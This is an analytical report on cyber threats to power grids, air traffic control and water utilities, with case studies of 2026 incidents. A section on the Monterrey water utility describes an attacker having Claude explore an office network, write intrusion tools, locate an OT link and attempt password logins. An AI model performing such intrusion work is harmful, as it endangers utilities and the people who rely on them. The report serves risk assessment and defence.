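If each of those 100,000 inverters produced 800 watts, together they would produce 80 megawatts. Experts believe that a regional blackout in Europe would require control of 6 to 10 gigawatts of solar power, according to DW's *How hackers could take down Europe's power supply* (2025). That is about 75 to 125 times the combined output of those inverters.

A small grid could be easier to disrupt than a continental one, which has far more generation with which to respond. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) found 66,379 solar devices and monitoring systems that were reachable from the internet, and linked at least 11,826 of them to known vulnerabilities. It then simulated an attack through the exposed devices on one island, using a research model of the island's grid. Manipulating 41.1 megawatts of generation pushed the voltage more than 10% below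 normal at 18 of the model's 37 connection points and overloaded 6 of its 89 lines. The simulation searched for the most harmful combination of changes, so these results are an upper bound on the damage.

Computing centres raise a related concern, because customers who rent processors can control how much electricity the processors use. In Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), *Bit2Watt*, a simulated disturbance equal to 2% of demand on a model of the European grid led to the loss of about 81% of demand. On a grid with a demand of 300 gigawatts, however, 2% would be 6 gigawatts, while the local power system in which Ji and colleagues simulated the processors' effect used just one megawatt. That simulation also assumed that all the processors changed their power use at exactly the same time, and no one tested the attack on a live grid.

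AI would help less with coordination here than in an attack on separate sites, because the cloud service already coordinates the devices. It would mainly help attackers find the flaw or gain access to the account. Grid reserves would still compensate for a small disturbance, and the company that runs the service could suspend the account once it noticed the misuse. In Germany, large producers must also keep a voice connection in case digital control fails, according to *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026).

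### Restarting a dead grid

If the equipment is undamaged, operators can usually end even a very large blackout within hours or a few days. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can start, so operators begin with a few stations, often hydroelectric, that can start from batteries or a diesel generator. This is called a black start.

The first station sends power over a line to a larger station, which can then start too. Operators connect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand balanced. This forms an electrical island, a small grid that runs by itself. When two islands are stable, operators match their frequency, voltage and timing before joining them.

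A small island is easy to destabilize. If it has a capacity of 500 megawatts and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, connecting a 50-megawatt district all at once makes the frequency fall at 0.625 hertz per second, as fast as when the invented 30-gigawatt grid lost 3 gigawatts. A mistake can black out the island again and force operators to start over.

In 2025, gas and hydroelectric stations and the connections with France and Morocco were crucial to the restart, according to an early analysis by the German university FAU (2025). By 04:00 the next morning, Red Eléctrica had power at all of Spain's transmission substations, and by 07:00 it had restored 99.95% of demand. Digital Substation reported that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

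Restarting the grid could take longer after an attack than after an accident, because staff would have to check whether the control systems were safe to use, and intruders might still be inside them. Substation batteries keep communications and switches working for only a limited time, so a long delay creates more manual work. ENTSO-E's panel recommended improving black-start capability, testing and communication, which would also help after an attack.

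### What would make an outage last for weeks?

An outage is more likely to last for weeks if the attack destroys equipment that is hard to replace. Large transformers are the best-known example. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers often build them to order for a particular site. Building and delivering one can take from many months to several years. Transport may require a special railway wagon or road trailer, and engineers then have to assemble, fill and test the transformer on site.

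Customers might not have to wait that long for power. Utilities can send power around the damaged site, install a spare or borrow a compatible transformer. If they could supply only 80% of demand, they could disconnect districts in turn, so that each had power about 80% of the time. The outage would be much worse if many transformers failed together, because utilities would run out of spares and alternative routes.

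*Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, explored a long outage caused by a cyberattack that damages generators on the US grid. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, wanted to know what insurers might have to pay. In the scenario, hackers break into more than 100 sites and spend months preparing. Protective relays make the attack unworkable at 57% of the control rooms, but the attackers still damage 50 generators. Operators also shut down undamaged generators until they understand the cause. The blackout leaves 93 million people without power in 15 states and Washington, DC.

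The study's three versions differed in the damage and the speed of recovery. The cost is the US economic output lost over five years.

| Version | Generators damaged | Time to restore 90% of power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | $243 billion |
| Slower recovery | 50 | 3 weeks | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | $1,024 billion |

One extra week without full power more than doubled the cost, though the number of damaged generators stayed the same. Faster recovery could therefore prevent much of the loss even if an attack succeeded.

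Lloyd's called the scenario improbable and said it was not a prediction. The study does not estimate today's risk or costs, since the grid, the economy and hacking have changed since 2015. It also assumed that attackers could physically damage dozens of generators within a short time, but the attacks in Ukraine and Poland did not destroy any. AI could shorten the months of research in the scenario, but the attackers would still have to defeat the relays.

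### Do differences between utilities protect the grid?

Past attackers had to study each site separately, because utilities buy different equipment, set it up differently and connect it in different ways.

AI reduces the work needed to study many different systems. Raymaker and colleagues had to pick out solar devices from about 166,000 candidates, which came from many manufacturers and often did not identify their maker. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 2,800 hours. The researchers used a language model to label the candidates, then trained a faster program that sorted 1.8 million. The language models still needed correction, because in small samples no more than about 60% of the devices they identified as solar equipment actually were. Recognising a device is also much easier than learning how to cause damage with it.

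Utilities that share suppliers can also share the same flaw. The ten largest manufacturers of solar inverters account for at least 86% of worldwide shipments, according to industry data cited by Raymaker and colleagues. Buying from several brands may not prevent this, since pv magazine reports that other companies sold the vulnerable inverters under their own names.

The argument that differences between sites make a widespread attack difficult is still fairly strong for large power stations and substations. Two sites with the same relay may still use different settings and wiring, and an AI agent that could learn these details quickly would still have to make the attack work at each site. The argument is weak for small solar and battery devices, which manufacturers sell in large numbers with the same software and often control through one service.

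Some differences in equipment also make a grid less stable. In Spain, ENTSO-E's panel found that many generators' protection settings did not follow the rules or suit the grid's needs. Utilities would be safer if their equipment came from several independent suppliers but all responded to a disturbance in the same agreed way.

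## What would an attack on air traffic control do?

An attack on air traffic control would probably strand passengers rather than crash aircraft, because controllers respond to failing equipment by slowing or stopping traffic. Aircraft on the ground can wait, and the number in the air falls as flights land. A grid operator has no equivalent option, because customers keep drawing power while the equipment fails.

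To cause a collision, an attacker would have to give controllers or pilots false information that they believed, or cut off their information when they had no time to react.

### Missing information and false information

A controller usually notices within seconds when a radar feed stops, and switches to a procedure learned in training. A misplaced label can be harder to notice because the screen can still look normal.

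Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same altitude, 80 nautical miles apart, each at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour). They close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If the controller's screen goes blank, the controller has up to five minutes to tell one of the pilots to change altitude. But if it shows one aircraft well to the side of its true path, the controller may see no reason to call either pilot.

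False information is also harder to produce, because controllers can compare radar, the aircraft's own broadcasts, the flight plan and the pilot's voice reports. A convincing deception has to make several of these sources agree.

### How controllers manage without radar or radio

With radar, controllers usually keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart on long-distance routes and 3 miles apart near airports. Without radar, they rely on pilots' reports of position and time, and may require ten minutes between aircraft on the same route. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 80 miles in ten minutes, so that route can hold only a sixteenth as many aircraft at each altitude. The wider spacing is safe but causes long delays.

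If the main radio fails, controllers can use backup radios, ask a neighbouring facility to take over or ask another pilot to relay a message. Pilots who hear nothing follow published rules about which route and altitude to fly, so controllers can predict what they will do. Bohrer and D’Innocenzio report in *INSIDE THE FAA’S COMMUNICATION BREAKDOWN* that the FAA is also introducing a text-message link for routine instructions.

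Airliners also carry collision-avoidance equipment that works without ground systems. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if two aircraft are about to come too close, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

A ground stop reduces the traffic that all of these methods must handle as flights land, so the danger is greatest at the start. About 3,500 flights were in the air when the FAA ordered the stop on 13 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026). If every flight lasted two hours and departures had been steady, half of those aircraft would have landed within an hour and the rest within two.

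### Where the fallbacks are weaker

Aircraft near a busy airport fly close together, which leaves less time to react to a failure. In April 2025, controllers handling traffic for Newark airport lost radar for up to 90 seconds and briefly lost radio contact. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers about 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds, twice the normal spacing between aircraft there.

Collision-avoidance equipment stops giving climb and descend instructions close to the ground, where a sudden descent could itself cause a crash. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's equipment had warned the crew of nearby traffic, but at that height it could not give them instructions for avoiding a collision.

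Several fallbacks can also fail together. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, killing 71 people. German investigators found that maintenance had degraded the Swiss control centre's radar system and disconnected its main telephone lines, and that one controller was handling two workstations. Controllers in Germany saw the danger but could not get through by telephone. The collision-avoidance equipment worked, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend, but both descended because the first crew followed the controller's instruction instead. International rules now state more clearly that pilots should follow the equipment.

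Nobody attacked the Swiss centre, but an attacker who struck during maintenance could find the same weaknesses. An intermittent fault can also be harder to manage than a total failure. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio that the November failure was especially difficult because it was a "rolling outage", which improved at one centre and then affected another. Controllers could not be sure which facility could accept the next aircraft.

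### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The failure began with an attempt to replace an old copper telephone line with fibre in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician from L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, tried and failed to install a new device there on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the device from being set up properly.

He "ultimately forced it through", FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), this started a chain of events on a backup copper line that flooded the network with messages.

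Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the flood reached more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is only 200 to 250 a second, but it destabilised the network's older equipment. Radar and communications became intermittent at up to 17 of the 22 regional centres, on both primary and backup lines. When officials could not quickly find the cause, they ordered the ground stop at 3:54 p.m. Eastern Time. They lifted it at 8:15 p.m.

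By 7 p.m., the flight-tracking company FlightAware had counted 3,719 cancellations and 10,218 delays. The disruption outlasted the stop because each aircraft normally flies several routes in a day, so one that misses its first flight also misses the next. ABC News' *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives these figures for the three days:

| Day | Scheduled flights | Flights affected |
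|---|---|---|
| Friday | Not given | About 12,000 unable to take off |
| Saturday | 41,000 | More than 6,600 cancelled |
| Sunday | More than 26,000 | Just over 1,300 cancelled |

*FAA Ground Stop* (Cartwright, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure for Sunday, more than 1,400, which includes international flights. Before the stop, airlines had been cancelling an average of 3.4% of US departures, so about 900 of Sunday's cancellations might have happened anyway.

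The total number of cancellations is less certain. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, puts it at nearly 10,000, but adding the weekend figures to FlightAware's incomplete count for Friday gives about 11,600. Using Bedford's figure for Friday instead gives nearly 20,000, though some of those flights may have left a day late.

#### Who was at fault?

The FAA and L3Harris agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, but emphasise different causes. Bedford blamed a bad installation and a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. The company said it had asked a router manufacturer for a software change.

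The FAA said it was replacing 20-year-old Cisco routers with Juniper equipment made by HPE. HPE told Burke its device had worked exactly as configured, and that HPE did not make the router that needed new software. Cisco did not comment.

Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the device and monitored the network inadequately. He also admitted that the FAA had not supervised the company closely enough. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department then asked its Inspector General to investigate L3Harris, including whether it had misrepresented its testing. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

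All of these parties have money or reputations at stake, so the Inspector General's findings should be better evidence than their statements. Still, the accounts suggest that testing the two types of router together might not have prevented the failure, because the test might also have needed to include the faulty fibre line, the copper backup and a technician who continued after an error. The government said that 68 similar devices had caused no problems, though MPR News reports that one in Texas also malfunctioned. Even 68 installations without a failure would rule out only a failure rate above about 4%.

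Officials said on the first evening that they saw no sign of a cyberattack, but they did not yet know the cause. The December testimony is stronger evidence against an attack because it explains the failure without requiring an attacker.

### What other failures show about shared weak points

The FAA's backup lines did not help in November because the flood reached them too. Earlier failures in different parts of aviation had the same basic problem.

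The pilot-notice failure of January 2023 began when contract workers accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronise the main database with its backup. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights and delayed about 10,000, although controllers still had radar and radio. The failure shows that a supporting service can stop departures, and that a backup gives little protection if a mistake can damage both copies. But the workers already had permission to change the files, so the accident does not show how hard it would have been for an outsider to get that permission.

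On 28 August 2023, a flight plan sent to NATS, Britain's national air traffic service, caused its software to shut down. The plan, for a journey from Los Angeles to Paris, was valid, but it contained two places with the same code, about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The software failed to distinguish them and could not identify which part of the route crossed Britain, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup then received the same plan and also shut down. Both failures happened within about 20 seconds.

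NATS had about four hours of flight plans stored, but staff then had to enter new ones by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of as many as 400. NATS took more than four hours to ask the software's maker for help. An independent review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority found that the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

The British software protected controllers from false information by shutting down. It could have protected them and kept running if it had set aside the one flight plan it could not process. The failure also shows that a harmful message can come from someone who has not broken into the network. But the software had handled more than 15 million plans without this problem, so an attacker would first have had to find the flaw, and NATS has since fixed it.

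In September 2025, criminals used ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, against Collins Aerospace's check-in and boarding system. Staff at Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and other airports had to check in passengers by hand or with backup computers, and Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. The incident shows that an attack on one supplier can disrupt airports in several countries. It is little evidence of whether the criminals could have entered an air traffic control network, because check-in software does not guide aircraft.

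A physical attack gives more direct evidence. In September 2014, a contractor set fire to communications equipment at the FAA's high-altitude centre near Chicago. The centre needed more than two weeks to return to full service, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Neighbouring centres took over its airspace, and no aircraft crashed. The contractor worked inside the building and knew the equipment, which a remote attacker would have to learn. But the neighbouring centres could help only because their own equipment still worked, whereas in November 2026 most of the country's centres had trouble at the same time.

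### Interference with satellite navigation

An attacker can feed false information to aircraft without breaking into a computer. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so jamming can drown them out and leave the receiver without a position. Spoofing imitates the signals to make the receiver calculate the wrong position.

GPS signal losses affecting aircraft more than tripled between 2021 and 2024, according to the International Air Transport Association. Much of the interference happens near conflict zones. In 2024, Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month because the approach it used there depended on GPS. Flights resumed after the airport introduced an approach that did not require GPS.

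When satellite navigation is jammed, pilots can usually manage with ground beacons, onboard sensors that track the aircraft's movement, or a controller's directions. Spoofing is more worrying because the aircraft may use the same false position in several systems. With ADS-B, for example, the aircraft broadcasts its satellite position to controllers, so the pilot's map and the controller's screen could show the same wrong position. Ground radar provides an independent check, as long as controllers have it and notice the difference.

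The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has also warned that interference can trigger false alarms from the equipment that alerts pilots when they are about to hit the ground. A crew that has heard several false alarms may react too slowly to a real one.

### Can someone invent an aircraft?

Like many OT protocols, ADS-B has no authentication. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast Protocol* (Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic, 2015) reviews research showing that false messages could make nonexistent aircraft appear or misreport the positions of real ones.

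Controllers can compare the broadcasts with radar, which would show no echo from an invented aircraft. Ground stations can also compare when they receive the same message. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. If a message gives an aircraft's position as halfway between two stations 30 kilometres apart, both should receive it at the same time. If the transmitter is instead beside one of them, the other will receive the message 100 millionths of a second later. This check works well where several stations receive the message, but less well over oceans and remote areas.

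#### How pilots react to false warnings

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) tested whether false signals could mislead pilots. Thirty airline pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator while the researchers imitated attacks on the collision-avoidance equipment, the ground-proximity warnings and the radio beams that guide landings. The pilots generally coped, but the attacks led to abandoned landings, unnecessary manoeuvres and diversions. In each type of attack, at least a third of the pilots switched off the affected system.

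Switching off a system that gives false warnings can be sensible, but it removes protection against real danger. An attacker might therefore make a collision more likely without deceiving a pilot about any particular aircraft. The simulator study cannot show how often this would lead to an accident, because each pilot faced only a few staged situations.

Crews on real flights have received similar false information. In March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received collision warnings about aircraft that were not there. Senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing that counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the warnings. In 2016, a man in Melbourne impersonated air traffic controllers by radio, and one airliner broke off its landing. None of these flights crashed, but the cases show that false information can change what a crew does.

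### Old equipment and the risk of replacing it

In September 2024, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the FAA considered 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. Together, these 105 systems made up 76% of the total. The reasons included shortages of spare parts and of people who could maintain the equipment. Of the 105 systems, 58 were critical to the safety and efficiency of flights, and some replacements were at least ten years away.

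FAA facilities still use floppy disks and paper slips, and staff sometimes 3D-print parts for obsolete machines, according to WNYC's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

Old equipment can be harder to attack than modern equipment. A copper line that connects one radar to one control centre may be hard to reach from the internet, while a modern network can give an intruder a route to many sites. But modern equipment can check who sent a message, encrypt it and alert engineers to unusual traffic. Whether replacement improves security depends on how well the FAA uses these features and separates the parts of the network.

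Converting the network from copper to fibre can itself cause failures. Bedford said the FAA had completed 3,700 conversions and had 1,500 left. One of the completed conversions led to a national ground stop. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of another ground stop during the remaining 1,500. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the FAA says it has since reduced this risk, so the true chance may be much lower. The FAA and L3Harris paused installation of the new devices on 17 November.

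Congress had approved $12.5 billion for modernisation in 2025. Days before the ground stop, the administration asked for $30 billion more, and afterwards raised the request to $50 billion. Bedford told lawmakers that the agency urgently needed $10 billion for items such as a new software platform and a secure digital network. Members of both parties asked for a detailed account of the $50 billion, and some noted that the FAA had not spent all of the earlier money. Bedford replied that the agency had committed about $3.5 billion of that money to later expenses, such as buildings for the new equipment.

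Better monitoring might have shortened the ground stop by helping engineers find the source of the flood sooner, but more money alone would not have stopped a technician from forcing an installation through.

### What could AI add?

CritBench, PLCBench and AISI's cyber ranges did not test AI models on air traffic software. Estimates of what AI could do to air traffic systems therefore have to rely heavily on past accidents and on test results from other software.

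AI would probably help attackers most with flaws like the one in Britain, which a model might find by searching the source code. An attacker without the code might have to send test flight plans to the live system, where staff could notice them and trace the sender.

An AI agent that gained an administrator's access to the telecommunications network could be more disruptive. In November, engineers struggled to find the source of a fault that nobody was trying to hide. An agent could create new faults as engineers fixed old ones, which might turn hours of disruption into days. But it would first have to get that access, and engineers could isolate parts of the network once they realised what was happening.

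An attacker could use AI-generated voices to impersonate controllers more convincingly over the radio. But pilots normally repeat each instruction back, so the real controller may hear a false one and correct it. AI would add little to jamming, which depends mainly on the transmitter's power and location.

The FAA could reduce several of these risks by giving each centre a backup for essential radar and radio that does not use the main network. The backup would need different equipment and separate administrator accounts; otherwise, the same flaw or stolen password could disable both.

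## Are attackers already using AI against utilities?

Attackers have used AI against at least one utility, but they did not reach its equipment. The attacks that disrupted US water systems and a British power plant in summer 2026 may not have involved AI. The table shows how strong the evidence is in the four main cases, though there are probably others.

| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | What the model did | What people did | Effect on equipment |
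|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, January 2026 | Strong: investigators recovered the attacker's files | Explored the office network, wrote tools, found a link to OT and tried passwords | Gave Claude the task | None found |
| Siemens PLCs in the United States, August 2026 | Moderate: five agencies said so, without explaining how they knew | Wrote scripts | Not stated | None reported |
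| US water systems, July 2026 | None known | Unknown, if anything | Connected to exposed PLCs and locked operators out | Lost pressure, flooding, manual operation |
| British power plant, July 2026 | None known | Unknown, if anything | Unknown | Four-day shutdown |

### The attacks on US water systems

Between 26 and 28 July 2026, hackers disrupted the controls of water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities. Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, was hit worst. The attackers shut down its operating controls and took its treatment plant and well offline, and crews restored them by hand, TechRadar reported. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency and that Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water.

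Some places lost water pressure or had flooding, but officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. By late August, CISA had counted more than 100 water systems that attackers targeted in July, fewer than one in 1,000 of the country's more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems.

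The attackers used simple methods. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they had targeted "very low-hanging fruit", small utilities whose controllers were reachable from the internet and still had default passwords.

Four days before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies updated a warning about a similar campaign that had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attackers who connected to badly configured PLCs using the manufacturers' programming software. At one site, they loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. This is more dangerous than locking operators out, because staff who cannot log in know something is wrong.

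#### Who did it?

Most of the evidence points to Iran, which has been at war with the United States since 28 February 2026. The FBI and its partner agencies attributed the wider PLC campaign to Iranian-affiliated hackers. Officials at first named nobody publicly for the Minnesota attacks, but a leaked industry memo linked those attacks to Iran. Schneier on Security's *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (2026) recorded that President Trump rejected that explanation and blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" government, though he offered no technical evidence.

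In November, Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) attributed a sustained campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain to CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with Siemens on the paper.

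#### Did they use AI?

The FBI's account of the incidents does not mention AI, and nothing in the attackers' known methods required it. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months assembling rented servers with commercial engineering software and needed no custom malware. It had leased some of the servers more than two years before the government's warning.

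This does not rule out AI, because a hacker who asked a chatbot how to use the engineering software would leave the same traces on a PLC as one who had read the manual. But without evidence of AI use, the July attacks mainly show how many utilities people can disrupt when the utilities all share the same basic weakness.

### The AI-generated scripts in advisory AA26-231A

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies, including the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common family of Siemens PLCs (NSA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, advisory AA26-231A, 2026). The hackers mainly targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

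Michael Garcia, a former senior CISA official, said the advisory was the first he had seen from CISA about a malicious actor using AI scripts against operational technology (OT), according to CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*.

AA26-231A describes hackers who were exploring targets and developing their tools, probably in preparation for later disruption. The agencies reported no stopped pumps or damaged machines. They did not name the hackers or explain why they concluded that AI had written the scripts. They may have had good evidence they could not publish, such as intelligence or an AI company's records. But outsiders cannot check the claim or tell how much of the work the hackers did themselves.

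Even if AI wrote all the code, that wouldn't prove the hackers needed it. Many professional programmers now let AI write most of their code, and hackers have the same reasons to do so. The advisory's more important claim is that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools for industrial systems. The agencies gave no measurements to support this, such as how long the hackers took or what they could do before using AI.

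Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, linked the script to the water attacks, writing that it targeted a device with a key role in them. Siemens PLCs were among those attacked in the Iranian-affiliated campaign. But they are so common that unrelated groups could easily choose them, and TechCentral.ie reported that it was unclear whether the same hackers were responsible. The advisory is therefore weak evidence that AI played a part in the July attacks.

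### The shutdown of a British power plant

In July 2026, around the time of the US water attacks, a cyberattack shut down a power plant in Britain for four days. The Telegraph attributed it to Iran-backed hackers. The Brussels Times' *Iranian hackers shut down British power plant* (2026) relays the Telegraph's report that the plant was relatively small and that the outage did not affect the country's overall supply. The authorities have not named the site. The plant's operators reported the attack to the National Cyber Security Centre, and the government then warned other energy companies.

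Markus Mueller, an executive at the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told Sabin he had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Unit 42 later found that CyberAv3ngers had targeted organisations in both countries, which fits this view but is only weak evidence about this plant. Mueller also said key details were still unknown, including the type of plant and which devices the hackers had reached.

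Sabin's article is about AI, but neither it nor The Brussels Times gives evidence that the hackers used AI against the plant, so the hack should not count as an AI attack.

The length of the shutdown is also hard to interpret. The plant was offline for four days, longer than any of the blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine. But those blackouts cut off customers, while here the rest of the grid replaced the missing power. The hackers may have damaged equipment that took four days to repair, or the operators may have kept an undamaged plant offline until they were sure the intruders had gone.

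### From an office network towards OT in Monterrey

The most detailed evidence comes from a failed attack on a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a campaign between December 2025 and February 2026 in which an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Researchers at Gambit Security, a security company, recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

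The attacker first gained access to the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial equipment, and identified it as a valuable target. According to Dragos, the attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT or meaningful knowledge of it.

Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran an automated login attempt, which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT. OpenAI's GPT models had a supporting role, analysing the stolen data and writing up the results in Spanish.

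This attack failed at reaching the system, the second of the four steps from a flaw to a disaster, because Claude could not guess the password. If the utility had kept a default password, the attacker might have got through, but would still have had to work out how to cause a physical effect. Many agents in PLCBench failed at that point.

Claude did most of the technical work. It wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring the network and stealing data, and revised it when something did not work. It also turned a basic tool for controlling hacked computers into a professional one within two days. Claude found the link to OT within hours of getting access to the office network. Dragos says this would take considerably longer by hand, based on its experience of other intrusions, but nobody timed a person doing the same job on the same network.

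Dragos concluded that the models had used well-known techniques and added no new way of attacking industrial equipment. It also said it had not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Those findings are more credible than its advice that utilities need more monitoring, because Dragos sells OT monitoring and has less reason to play down what AI can do. However, the assessment is several months old, and attackers can now use stronger models.

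The probably AI-written wiping script used in Poland in December 2025 is a weaker case, because it hit a manufacturing company, not a utility.

### What did AI add?

Most of the experts Sabin interviewed thought AI mainly saves attackers time and expertise. Mueller said attackers once might have had to buy a device or study its manuals before targeting it. Diana Kelley, of the security company Noma Security, said AI reduces what attackers need "to take advantage of weaknesses that already exist". On this view, utilities face faster versions of the same attacks, and the old defences still work. AA26-231A supports this view in one respect, because the agencies recommend familiar measures such as taking PLCs off the internet, installing patches and strengthening passwords.

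The other reading is that if AI saves attackers enough time, it changes who can attack and how many sites they can attack at once. If a small team has 1,000 hours and each site takes 50, including 40 to learn about the equipment, the team can attack 20 sites. If AI makes the learning ten times faster, each site takes 14 hours and the team can attack 71. The technique is the same at each site, but the total damage could be more than three times as great.

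The saving depends on how much the team must learn about each site. If it attacked only PLCs with default passwords and needed one hour for each, it could already attack 1,000 sites. It would probably run out of easy targets before it ran out of time, so AI would add little. This may describe the July water attacks, which reached many towns without any known help from AI. The saving should matter more at large power stations and substations, where each site has its own equipment and settings.

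The two readings are compatible, but the evidence for the first is better. The Monterrey case supports both, since the techniques were old but the attacker was new to operational technology. However, it is only one case, and the attacker failed. There is no documented case yet of AI letting a group disrupt more utilities than it could have otherwise.

### What data would settle the question?

The number of attacks alone would not show whether attackers are using AI. Attacks on utilities increased in 2026, but Iran also had more reason to attack, and the FBI and its partners thought the escalation was probably a response to the war. Shorter attacks would not settle the question either, because both explanations predict them.

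It would be more useful to know whether the attackers had any experience with OT. If AI mostly helps established groups, the same groups should keep appearing in incident reports. If it brings in new attackers, investigators should find more groups like the one in Monterrey, with no history of attacking industrial systems. Investigators could also record how many sites each group attacked in a month and how much the equipment differed from site to site.

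Investigators could separate the effect of AI from that of the war by comparing attacks on easy targets with attacks on hard ones. The war gives attackers a reason to hit both. AI should help more with targets that require specialist knowledge, so if AI is widening the threat, attacks on these targets should grow faster than attacks on PLCs with default passwords.

To tell whether attackers are becoming more skilled, we would need data on failed attacks as well as successful ones. Suppose the number of successful attacks doubled from 10 to 20 in a year. If attempts also doubled, from 100 to 200, attackers became more active but no more skilled. If attempts stayed at 100, the success rate doubled. Public reports rarely give the number of attempts, partly because utilities do not notice all of them.

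### Why the count is unreliable

Many incidents stay secret. Minnesota law keeps individual cyberattack reports from the public, according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*. Only four of the more than 30 affected communities had themselves disclosed the effects, so outsiders could not compare what happened at the rest. Britain has not named the power plant involved in its incident. Some utilities may not know they were attacked. Managers at the Polish plant, for example, first blamed a contractor.

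Published totals also measure different things. CISA's figure of more than 100 is for water systems that attackers targeted but did not necessarily disrupt. The CyberAv3ngers campaign that began in November 2023 compromised at least 75 devices, but one utility can own several. The two figures therefore do not show how much the threat has grown.

Attribution is also uncertain, because different groups can use the same commercial software and rented servers, and an attacker may want another country to take the blame. To judge what AI has changed, analysts need to know how many attackers there are and how many sites a single team can attack. They will overestimate the first if they mistake one group for two, and the second if they mistake two groups for one.

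AI use is even harder to detect. Investigators at a utility can see the commands that reached its equipment, but usually not the conversation in which a model suggested them. The Monterrey case is well documented only because researchers obtained the attacker's files. If researchers obtained such files in one of every 20 AI-assisted attacks, a single documented case would suggest about 20 attacks in total, but nobody knows the real proportion.

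Counts of AI-assisted attacks can also be too high. Analysts may mistake a person's tidy code for a model's, and press reports can attach an AI label to an attack because it happened in the same month as one that used AI. One incident can appear in several databases. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), for example, is an AI-written summary of press coverage of the Monterrey attack, so anyone who counted it alongside the Dragos investigation would count the same attack twice.

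## Can operators fix weaknesses faster than attackers find them?

Software companies that own their code can now find and fix flaws much faster with AI. Utilities mostly run equipment that other companies designed, and they usually cannot install fixes as quickly. They can often protect themselves sooner in other ways, such as taking a controller off the internet.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

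Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a software library, which is shared code that programmers build into their own products. A manufacturer has used the library in a controller, and a power company has installed that controller in 300 substations. The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its models' findings in open-source software lists a real flaw that could spread this way. It is a high-severity flaw in a library for OPC UA, a common format for exchanging data between industrial machines.

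Someone first has to confirm the flaw. Anthropic has engaged six security firms to reproduce findings, judge their severity and write reports for the people who maintain the library. A model can help by supplying an input that triggers the flaw, but the firms review findings much more slowly than models produce them. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings.

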